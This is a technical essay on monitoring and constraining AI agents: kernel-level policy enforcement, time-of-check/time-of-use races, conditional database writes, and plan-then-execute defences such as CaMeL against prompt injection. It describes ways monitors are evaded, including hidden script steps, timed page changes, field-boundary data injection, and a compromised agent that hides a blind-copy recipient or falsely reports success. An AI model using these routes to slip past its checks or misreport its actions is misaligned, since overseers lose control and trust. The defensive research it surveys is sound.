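*ActPlane* includes an experiment on this weakness. The system is meant to enforce the instructions that software projects write for coding agents. The instruction files of 64 popular projects contained 2,116 statements, 64% of which tell the agent to do or avoid something. A kernel monitor could enforce 45% of these policies. Most of the others concern the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't inspect, or matters such as the agent's reasoning and style.

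A kernel cannot enforce "run the full test suite before committing" directly, because the instruction doesn't specify which command runs the project's tests. The agent can usually identify that command because it has read the code. ActPlane therefore lets the agent translate the instruction into a precise rule, such as killing any process that tries to commit unless the test command has finished successfully since the last change to the source code. In a trial, GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies that the kernel could enforce into rules that compiled, for under three cents each.

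ActPlane's monitor runs on eBPF, a Linux facility that lets an administrator attach small programs to fixed points in the kernel, called hooks. It attaches to the hooks for starting a process, opening, reading, writing or deleting a file, and connecting to the network. At each event, it compares the rules with what it has recorded about the process and the file. It can block the operation before it happens, kill the process just afterward, or allow the operation and send the agent a reminder. The hooks fire however the operation was started, including when a script starts a program that starts another.

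ActPlane lets the agent write rules for itself, although a prompt injection could corrupt them. Rules that a trusted process loads before the agent starts apply for the whole run, and rules that the agent adds later can tighten them but never loosen them. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore at worst leave it without rules of its own. Only the rules loaded beforehand count as a security guarantee, while the agent's own rules help an agent that is trying to comply.

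For the main test, the developers generated five recorded runs for each of their 38 sample rules, two that complied and three that broke the rule. One violation was direct, one went through a script, and one was in an auxiliary file behind a harmless-looking command. An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B then continued each run under five monitors, including a judge model and FIDES, a system that keeps security labels on data at the level of tool calls. An outcome counted as correct if the agent returned to compliance after a violation or finished a compliant run without wrongful interference.

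| Monitor | Correct outcomes | Violations put right (of 114) | Compliant runs left alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model on each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns on each tool call | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane, refusals without explanation | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

The monitors did about equally well on direct violations but differed on indirect ones. When a harmless-looking command hid the forbidden step, the three tool-call monitors caught almost nothing. The overall percentages therefore depend on how many indirect violations the test contains, and the developers deliberately included many. Another language model judged the outcomes, though the developers reviewed its doubtful cases and 50 random ones by hand.

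The cause of the fourth row's low score surprised me more than the score itself. ActPlane without explanations detected nearly as many violations as the full version (75.4% against 77.2%).

 

With an explanation, 97.7% of detections led the agent to comply, compared with 31.4% without one. An agent that sees only "permission denied" can't tell which rule it has broken, so it tries something else. But the monitor also wrongly interfered with 18 compliant runs when it gave explanations, compared with one when it gave none. Most of the 18 came from rules that the translating model had written too broadly.

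*ActPlane* reports that, with 32 rules loaded, running time rose by 1.9% for a replay of typical agent work and 6.5% for compiling the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal. In a separate test of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. With rules drafted from the task descriptions, ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

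### What a kernel event leaves out

ActPlane missed 28 unsafe tasks. The harm occurred in a chat message in some, in the text of a file in others, and inside another service in the rest, through an upload or a database change. System calls don't reveal these harms, which depend on what the data mean or what a remote program does with them.

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for agent monitors, Errico (2026) objects that fixed rules are enough only for actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting the production database. Other actions depend on context. An email to an outsider is suspect if the agent has just read customer records. Deleting records looks dangerous, but it is correct if the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. Sometimes the monitor has too little information to decide and should hold the action until it has more.

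A kernel monitor can detect that a process opened a file or a connection, but not that the agent sent an email or queried a database. It also can't read encrypted traffic and has no record of what the user asked for. Errico concludes that kernel monitoring alone can enforce the absolute prohibitions but not the rules that depend on context, and the specification bars vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone. Errico rates code inside the agent's own software as having the fullest context, but it is easier to bypass. The specification contains no measurements, so these ratings are one engineer's judgement.

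Errico's objection goes too far in doubting that a kernel monitor alone can tell whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. ActPlane can detect this by labeling any process that reads a credentials file, and a rule can then refuse that process's connections to outside addresses. The order of events and the movement of data between files and processes are forms of context that the kernel can record.

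System calls don't reveal the user's intention or the state of a remote application. In the airline benchmark, cancelling a booking that qualifies and cancelling one that doesn't would produce much the same system calls, with the same connection to the same server. A record of earlier system calls doesn't distinguish the two, because the difference lies in the airline's database. ActPlane's design partly supports Errico's point, since it relies on the agent to translate the project's instructions into commands and paths before the kernel can enforce anything.

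### Closing channels and joining layers

The most direct way to remove channels that the tool-call monitor can't check is to take away the agent's general shell and give it only named tools. An agent that answers customers or manages a calendar may lose little, and the results of Shi and colleagues and of Reddy and colleagues show how well simple rules work under this restriction. An agent that can't run arbitrary programs loses most routes through child processes, background jobs and direct connections. The harness's own operations remain, as do requests from tool servers back to the harness.

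Coding agents can't give up so much, because building and testing software means running programs. About 60% of the checks in the rules that *ActPlane* derived from real projects concern running a command. Replacing the shell with a "run the tests" tool still leaves a gap, because the tool executes files that the agent may have written. In ActPlane's experiment, the violations behind harmless-looking commands had this form, and these were the violations that tool-call monitors almost never caught.

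An operator can instead leave the shell in place and force all network traffic through a gateway. In the runs by Toyoda and colleagues, this stopped both direct connections in the workload, as the kernel sensor confirmed. The gateway is a strong measure for a rule such as "the inventory must not leave the company", because data that never reach the network can't leave through it. It doesn't stop an agent from deleting or corrupting local files. It also doesn't settle what may pass through the permitted route. The filter in Claude Cowork failed on this point when it approved an upload to the right company but the wrong account.

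Forced routing also works only if it is actually in effect. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in its cybersecurity tests found that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated models to the internet, which let them reach real systems. Guardscope guards against such errors by sending one forbidden action before each run and proceeding only if the monitor refuses it and logs the refusal. The same test would suit a production system, though it shows only that the tested route is closed.

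The remaining option is to combine layers. Errico recommends a monitor with access to the application's context for most decisions, backed by a kernel monitor for absolute prohibitions. Toyoda and colleagues reach a similar view but warn that the layers must really differ, because five channels escape every gateway and harness check, however these are combined. They also say that combining these upper layers adds information but no coverage. Their own table shows that this is too strong, since a permission chain together with a network block would check five channels and close a sixth.

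The case for adding a check in the kernel is better. The permission chain and gateway checked the seven tool calls in the workload, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together, they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

A rule that relates a tool call to a system call would also require the two monitors to share their records and link each system call to the tool call that caused it. Kernel records don't identify the tool call, so Toyoda and colleagues had to match the two logs afterward, by process and by target. Sistla and colleagues' disposable layers avoid part of the problem, because every system call in a layer belongs to a known command.

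Even a complete join on the agent's machine covers only that machine. When the consequential step is a change in someone else's database, the surest place for the check is the service that makes the change. In Reddy and colleagues' control experiment, for example, the retail tools reject a forbidden cancellation and return an error, so the agent needs no gate in front of them.

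## What can change between the check and the action?

A check in the right place can still fail if the thing it approved changes before the action happens. Bishop and Dilger (1996) describe the classic case in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. A UNIX program that runs with the administrator's rights has to save data in a file that an ordinary user has named, /tmp/X. It should write there only if the user has permission to, so it first calls "access" to check this with the kernel. If the user has permission, the program calls "open" to open /tmp/X for writing. Between the two calls, the user deletes /tmp/X and makes the same name refer to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file, although it only checked the deleted one. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

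In every TOCTOU flaw, a program checks that an object has some property, then acts as if the object still has it after that has changed. An attacker needs an interval between the check and the action, and a way to change the property during that interval. For example, checking a file and then acting on it in a separate call would be harmless if the file were in a directory that the attacker couldn't alter.

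Checking a file by its path name is dangerous because the kernel follows the path from directory to directory each time a program uses the name, so anyone who can alter a directory along the way can redirect it to a different file. Opening a file gives the program a *file descriptor*, a number that refers to the file itself, and no other process can redirect that. It is therefore safer to open the file once, then check it and write to it through the same descriptor. This settles which file the program uses, but not what the file contains. Bishop and Dilger point out that if the program is going to read the file, an attacker who can edit it doesn't need to redirect anything.

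Thirty years later, programmers still get this wrong. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) reports incomplete fixes for such races in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate, and in the package manager rpm. Both repaired programs still looked up some path by name.

### Two readings of one request

Monitors can have the same flaw. A *system-call wrapper* intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, checks their arguments and passes them on. It seems to meet Anderson's three requirements, since it is protected from the program, sits on the path of every call and is fairly small. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that attackers could get past several of them. The wrapper read an argument, such as a file path, from the program's memory, and the kernel later read it again. Another part of the program could change the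 argument between the two reads. In one toolkit, 16 of 23 wrappers had at least one such flaw. The interval between reads in that toolkit was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, less than five microseconds on the machine used, yet the attacks Watson tried succeeded every time.

Many of these wrappers ran inside the kernel, but they could still be raced because the wrapper and the kernel each read the request separately. Wrappers that relied only on values the kernel already held, such as the identity of the process, did not have this problem. Watson concluded in Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) that wrappers "are a bad idea" on ordinary operating systems, and that the check belongs in the kernel's own code for using an object.

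Linux had already used this approach. In *Linux Security Modules*, Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) put their checks just before the access, after the kernel has translated the name into its internal object. FreeBSD, another UNIX-like system, does something similar for file writes. Watson (2013), in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility*, explains that the kernel locks the file before the check and releases it only after the write, so that the file's security label cannot change in between. The kernel does not pass the data to the check, because they are still in the program's memory, where they could change. The policy therefore cannot test the contents, but what it does test still holds when the write happens.

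### Seconds instead of microseconds

A monitor on tool calls has much the same problem as those wrappers. It approves the text "upload report.txt", and a later program resolves that name to a file and reads its contents. Although the harness can keep the text of the call fixed, it can't stop the file from changing before that program runs.

The interval between check and action is also far longer for agents. In a flaw that Naeem and Henry studied in runc, a program that starts software containers, the median interval was at most 28 microseconds, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs. An agent that looks at a web page and decides where to click may take ten seconds, more than 300,000 times as long. If an agent reads a calendar early in a task and sends an invitation several steps later, the interval includes every step in between, and whole plans can become outdated in this way. In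 that time, a colleague's edit, a scheduled job or another agent can invalidate the check by accident, without any attacker.

The checker may also be the model itself. Suppose a user asks for a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The model reads the price, decides it is low enough and issues a click on "buy". The click doesn't include the $600 limit, so a monitor that receives only the tool call can't recheck the price against it. A judge model could compare the price with the user's request before the click goes through, but running the judge would add time in which the price could change.

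Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers and identifies authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever" as a recurring cause of security problems. This problem affects files, web pages, permissions that outlive their purpose, and descriptions of outside tools, which a client may inspect when it first connects and never check again. Only two of the papers focus mainly on time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problems, one in sequences of tool calls and the other in browsers.

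### TOCTOU-Bench and its three countermeasures

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo's 97 tasks by removing the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They labelled a task vulnerable if, in its correct sequence of calls, an early call reads something, such as an inbox, and a later call relies on it not having changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable.

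They tried a countermeasure at each of three stages, with GPT-4o as the main model. Before the agent starts, a model rewrites the user's request to encourage the agent to act in a single step or to check again immediately before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. While the agent works, a monitor watches for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o picked out in advance from the tool descriptions, and halts the agent before it completes a pair. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.

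The last countermeasure fuses a risky pair of calls into one tool, so the harness runs both without returning to the model in between. In the simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five if those percentages refer to all 66 tasks. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other measure, by which 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable before any countermeasure, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. No attacker took part in these tests, so both measures count opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

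The small gain is unsurprising because most useful tasks require the agent to read something and act on it. The risky pattern is therefore usually the task itself, and rewording the request can't remove it. Lilienthal and Hong think rewriting would work better on open-ended requests, which leave the agent more choice of tools. A monitor also can't recognise a dangerous pair of tools from their descriptions alone, since the danger depends on what the user wants done with the result.

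Fusing is more promising because it takes the model's inference out of the interval, though it works only when the model has nothing to decide between the two calls. A fused tool can look up a channel's members and message all of them, but it can't judge whether to pay an unfamiliar invoice unless someone has written that judgement into the tool. Another program could also still act in the 0.07 seconds between the fused calls.

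### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

A web page can change within a single step, after a browser agent decides where to click but before it clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent has chosen. They tested ten open-source agents, including Browser-Use, UI-TARS, Agent-S and sample agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 14 cases.

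Nine cases used pages that Jiang and colleagues built to change on a fixed schedule. For example, a subscription box appears over a link, a ticket price rises from $500 to $700, or a one-time password expires. The other five used live content, including rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, price quotes on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google Sheet. Because Jiang and colleagues chose or built every page for its changes, the results show that the agents can fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary browsing. Some failures are also mild. On the two price sites, where quotes change every few seconds, an agent fails if it reports a quote that has since been updated.

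Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five cases in which the layout moved and failed the other nine. They differ because the seven click at screen coordinates, which, like a path name, refer to whatever is there at the time. The three refer to an element of the page, as a file descriptor refers to a file. If the element has gone, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. But a reference to the "buy" button doesn't help when only the price beside it changes.

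As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues added a check just before each action. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is about to act, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. They ran each test case ten times on OpenAI's sample agent. Every case failed at least once without the check, and adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference. No case failed with the check, which added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

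However, this test counts a cancelled action as a success even if the agent never finishes the task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless advertisement refresh can also trigger the check, but they don't report how often the check would interrupt normal work. On a page that updates every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds might hardly ever be allowed to act. The check also covers only the page, so it finds no change if the seller's server has raised the price but the page still shows the old one.

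### A second look at the status report

Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between their check and the action. In the inventory scenario, suppose the monitor inspects the status report, the agent spends ten seconds composing a message to go with it, and the monitor inspects the report again before the upload. A faulty background job could copy the inventory over the report at any time, including between the second inspection and the upload.

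| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The monitor reads the report and finds no inventory data. |
| 0.00–10.00 s | The model composes the message. |
| 10.00 s | The monitor reads the report again and finds no inventory data. |
| 10.13 s | The upload command opens the report by name and sends what is in it. |

Without the second inspection, the inventory leaks if the job runs at any moment in these 10.13 seconds. The second inspection catches a copy made at 4 seconds but misses one made at 10.05 seconds. If the job is equally likely to run at any moment, the second inspection stops about 99% of the leaks. A third inspection at 10.10 seconds would shrink the interval to 0.03 seconds, but some time always passes between the last inspection and the upload. To close the gap, the monitor has to copy the report to a place where nothing else can write, then inspect and send that copy.

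Attackers differ from faulty jobs in that they can choose their moment. Jiang and colleagues consider an attacker who knows that planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely, and who changes the page once. If the remaining interval lasts *w* seconds and is shorter than that range, the chance of hitting it is at most

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

With *w* = 0.13 and planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this comes to 2.6%. In practice the attacks succeeded less often. Changing the page at 13 seconds worked in 2 of 1,000 trials, and changing it at a random time in that range worked in 3 of 1,000. These rates are reassuring for a single purchase. But an attacker who could try 500 times at 0.2% each would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though many of the failed attempts would alert the user.

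### Tests inside the write

Databases can eliminate the interval between the check and the action by making the check part of the write. For example, the agent's tool can send a single instruction to publish a catalogue entry only if its validation status is still "passed". The database then checks the status and publishes the entry in one step.

A conditional write changes the unit of enforcement by making the check and the write one event. Repeating the check leaves them separate, with no decision covering the write. The condition can state the facts that matter, or just require that the record still has the same version number, which goes up with every change. The database can also lock the record so that nobody else can change it until the agent's write is done.

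Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these options on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. In 3,520 scripted trials of each option, a second program changed the data between the check and the write wherever the option allowed it. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an audit note, were harmless.

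| Safeguard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Repeated check, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version number tested in the write | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Facts tested in the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

(A completion counts as safe if the final state is valid, even if the other program brought it about. The lock scores highest partly because it makes the other program wait until the agent has finished.)

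A repeated check does no better than no check when the change falls between that check and the action. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes with a repeated check were unsafe in any configuration, compared with up to 66% of writes without one. A repeated check is therefore reasonable protection against accidents where nothing better is available, but not against someone who can control the timing.

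The version test works only if the software around the model records the version number at the time of the read. When Zheng and colleagues used the version that the model had written into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests, though the Qwen and Gemma models rarely made this mistake. If the record had since changed to the version the model gave, the test passed even though the model had read a different one. When the software recorded the version instead, there were no unsafe writes, so there is no reason to pass the number through a model.

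Testing the facts blocks far less useful work than testing the version, but it protects only against dangers that someone has thought of. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the fact test missed all five. The version test stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two in other tables, which were a new job that depended on a file due for deletion and a quota that had run out.

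A *snapshot*, a frozen copy of the data, gives the agent a consistent view, but the real data can change in the meantime. Zheng and colleagues added a condition to the file deletion that looked for jobs depending on the file. The database evaluated this condition on a snapshot from the moment the instruction started. The snapshot didn't include a job that another program was adding at that moment, and all 100 deletions in that test went wrong. No deletions went wrong when both programs had to take the same lock first. A system that works on copies therefore still needs a test when it puts the results back. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent's tool calls ahead of time on private copies of the files and validates each result against the real state before the task can use it. The system is meant to save time, and it made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, with no wrongly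 accepted result in 4,010 audited records.

Locks avoid stale copies, but they make everyone else wait. In the timed tests, the agent's model had finished inference before the database took the lock, so the lock lasted well under a second. Holding a lock through ten seconds of inference would noticeably delay other users of a shared database.

When the database refuses a write, the agent also needs an explanation. When Zheng and colleagues told models that a version had changed and gave them possibly outdated data, the models retried the same unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. The rate was 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value. The database would refuse the retries too, but under a weaker check, each retry is another chance for the unsafe write to go through.

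Web pages offer neither locks nor conditional clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers add both. An agent could briefly freeze part of a page while it acts, or submit a click with a precondition, such as the identity of the button and the text beside it. The browser would carry out the click only if the precondition still held. These protections would cover only data the browser has, so a limit on the price would have to go to the seller's server with the order.

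## Can a plan be approved once and then carried out?

A database can check a single write as it happens, but a user who gives an agent a task cares about all of its steps. Many designers therefore want the user or a policy to approve the whole plan before the first step runs. This makes the time between check and action as long as the task, so the approval is of little use unless the plan also specifies what must not change in the meantime.

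### Why approve plans at all

People are poor at judging an agent's actions one by one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 had to go beyond the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of such prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the loss of attention from repeated prompts *approval fatigue*.

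Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what the study was about. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people may be more careful on their own projects, but that doesn't explain the decline within a session.

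Reviewers seem to pay more attention to plans than to single prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. Many of these rejections are probably about design rather than danger, so the figure isn't evidence that people would spot a harmful step in a plan. But a plan lets the reviewer see what a step is for. Deleting a customer table looks alarming by itself but reasonable after steps that copy the table and verify the copy.

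Avoiding reviewer fatigue is a weaker reason for approving whole plans than it used to be, because a model can review each action without tiring. Claude Code now sends each tool call to a classifier by default for individual and team subscribers. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Codex has a similar reviewer, although Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it and warn against treating it as a guarantee. A plan can still be made before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, whereas a reviewer of single actions has to judge each one after the agent may have read hostile text.

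### Programs written before the data arrive

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this arrangement *plan-then-execute*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the result to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email. The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a further safeguard. A program checks the plan against fixed policies before anything runs, and the plan can't be changed afterward.

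Often the planner can't fill in every argument in advance. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's title and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns such a request into a program. For this one, the program might be:

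```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("Where should Bob's mail go?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL extends an earlier design by Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

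1. A *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the code line by line. To extract something from untrusted text, it calls a *quarantined model*, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. The address comes from the notes, so it is as untrustworthy as they are.
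4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their origins. If the user already trusts the address, the email goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

Without the last step, an attacker who can edit the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned but send the document to the wrong person. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) separates the two protections. *Control-flow integrity* means that the agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can choose between branches already in the program but can't add new ones. Policies on the arguments are still needed to stop planned calls from running with harmful values, such as the attacker's address.

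*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that attacks can still succeed when the plan is fixed in advance. It tested attacks that insert false boundaries between data fields, so that an attacker's text appears to belong to a trusted field. The attacks succeeded in 49.1% of cases without a defence and in 25.0% with CaMeL's fixed program but no policies. Adding the policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because the released code lost track of a value's origin when the quarantined model extracted it. A correct interpreter would avoid this implementation fault.

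The DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the problem on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published result as a near-zero rate of successful attacks with utility still high. Later tests also found that attacks rarely succeeded, but they found much lower utility. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran CaMeL through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter may have caused some of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks.

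*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar tradeoff on newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut the attacks' success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence in the comparison, but completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. For low-stakes work, many users would reasonably choose PromptArmor.

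### What an approved plan must fix

An approval is useful only if the monitor can check whether the agent is still doing what the user approved. The plan has to fix the order of the actions, because running the tests after a release doesn't replace running them before it. It also has to fix each argument, either as an exact value or as a permitted range. It has to include every fact the user relied on and a way to check it. The plan also has to define what counts as a deviation, because no run matches its plan in every detail. For example, repeating a failed network request shouldn't void the approval, but switching to another server should.

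A CaMeL program fixes the order of tool calls and some of their arguments. It tests the facts it depends on only if the privileged model has written tests for them. It can also be hard to analyze automatically before it runs because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, Python lets a variable change type and lets errors redirect the program. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

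The action that the agent runs must also be the one that was approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this with European payment rules, under which the code a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee that the payer saw. The researchers tested how common agent frameworks handle a pause for approval. In four of the eight cases where they could measure whether an approval was tied to specific arguments, someone could change the arguments after the approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the stored state when the agent resumes. In five cases, restoring an earlier state let one approval authorise the same action twice.

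Kodathala and colleagues' remedy is a gateway outside the agent's control. It stores the exact call, has the user's phone sign a digest of it, and later executes the stored call, even if the agent submits a different one the second time. In their scripted tests, this stopped every attempt to swap the arguments or reuse an approval.

### What the approver sees

Binding doesn't help a user who has approved the wrong thing. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The agent, which has been compromised, adds a blind copy to an outside address and omits only that copy from its description of the action. The researchers gave this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. All 15 refused when they saw a card that the gateway had generated from the call itself, because the card listed both recipients.

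The models refused 30% of the 23 attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the description. Most of those refusals happened because the test emails contained placeholder text that only the card displayed. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%. The experiment shows what information an approver needs, but no people took part, so it doesn't show how often a busy person would use that information.

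A user who approves a plan should see the steps that will run, as produced by trusted software, rather than the agent's summary of them. A careless approval still does more harm when it covers many actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who can tick "allow similar" to permit later actions of the same kind, and an attacker who tries to stretch that permission to a new recipient. When the simulated user checked the main fields but sometimes missed a change, the option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. When the user approved without reading 30% of the time, the option raised it from 30% to 70%. The rates depend on how the simulation models users, but approving a plan without reading it carries the same danger.

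### A release plan that meets a surprise

Suppose an agent is to release version 2.4 of a company's web service. The user approves this plan:

| Step | Action | What the approval fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run all the tests | The exact version of the code, commit A; every test must pass |
| 2 | Look up the version now in service | Expected answer: 2.3 |
| 3 | Build the package | From commit A only |
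| 4 | Install it on one server and wait 30 minutes | Server 1; errors must stay below 1% of requests |
| 5 | Install it on the other servers | Servers 2 to 20; the same package |

Step 2 returns 2.3.1. A colleague released an urgent security fix overnight, and commit A doesn't contain it. If the agent continues, it will remove the fix from every server, even though each action and argument is exactly what the user approved. The only sign of the problem is that the result of step 2 differs from the expected answer.

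**Stopping** is simple and safe here because the first two steps have changed nothing outside the agent's workspace, though the release is late and the user has to start again. Stopping during step 4 would be less simple because one server would be left on the new version. A plan therefore also needs to specify how to stop at each step, such as by reinstalling the old package.

**Replanning with fresh approval** lets the agent propose something nobody foresaw, such as merging the fix into commit A to make commit B, rerunning the tests and releasing B. The user sees what has changed in the plan and decides again. This interrupts the user a second time, and the new plan lacks one of the original's protections because the agent has now read outside data. If the version record also contained a planted instruction to run a "migration script", that script could appear in the new plan as a plausible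 extra step. The user would have to notice it, unless a separate policy already forbade it.

**Replanning within bounds** moves this decision into the original approval. The user might allow the agent to merge one fix from the company's release branch, if the merge causes no conflict and all tests pass again. The monitor checks these conditions, and the agent continues without asking. But the user has then authorised a commit that did not exist when they gave approval. If an attacker can write to the release branch, malicious code could reach the servers under that approval.

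For most releases, the best arrangement is probably to list a few routine repairs in advance, ask about any other surprise, and stop if nobody answers. The repairs should draw only on sources that an attacker can't easily change.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can revise a plan within set limits. A central program runs the plan by assigning its steps to different agents, some of which may be malicious. An agent that fails can only pick a reason from a fixed list, and none of its own text reaches the model that revises the plan. That model repairs the unfinished steps using a fixed set of operations. The central program accepts the new plan only if it stays within the capabilities the user authorised at the start and sends each agent's output only to permitted recipients.

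Mallick and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark they designed for attacks on replanning, with two versions of GPT-5.6:

| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% and 88.0% | 64.3% and 65.7% |
| ControlValve, which replans only within its original policy | 69.8% and 80.4% | 54.3% and 34.3% |
| Magentic-One, with no defence | 35.0% and 47.8% | – |

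The attacks that still succeeded against Kaer mostly relied on an agent that returned false output but reported success, which did not trigger replanning. Having a language model check each output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8%. In the release plan, the equivalent attack is a version lookup that falsely returns "2.3", which no bound on replanning would catch.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

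The main objection to plans is that the steps of many tasks become clear only during the run. A checkout page may require the agent to log in, and the login may require a one-time password sent by email. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 such tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models tested, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can adjust it during the run, completed 30% to 37% with the three commercial models.

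A score of zero is a serious result, but the test put CaMeL at a disadvantage in two ways. Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out replanning with fresh approval. They also made every task depend on something the agent could learn only during the run. AgentDojo is skewed the other way, since by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks need such replanning. Most of the 68 tasks that CaMeL failed in SecureClaw's rerun must therefore have failed for another reason, such as badly written programs, strict policies or the adapter.

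A plan can include branches for events that may or may not happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner writes the whole program before anything appears on the screen. A quarantined vision model later checks conditions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the computer-use programs were fallbacks that never ran.

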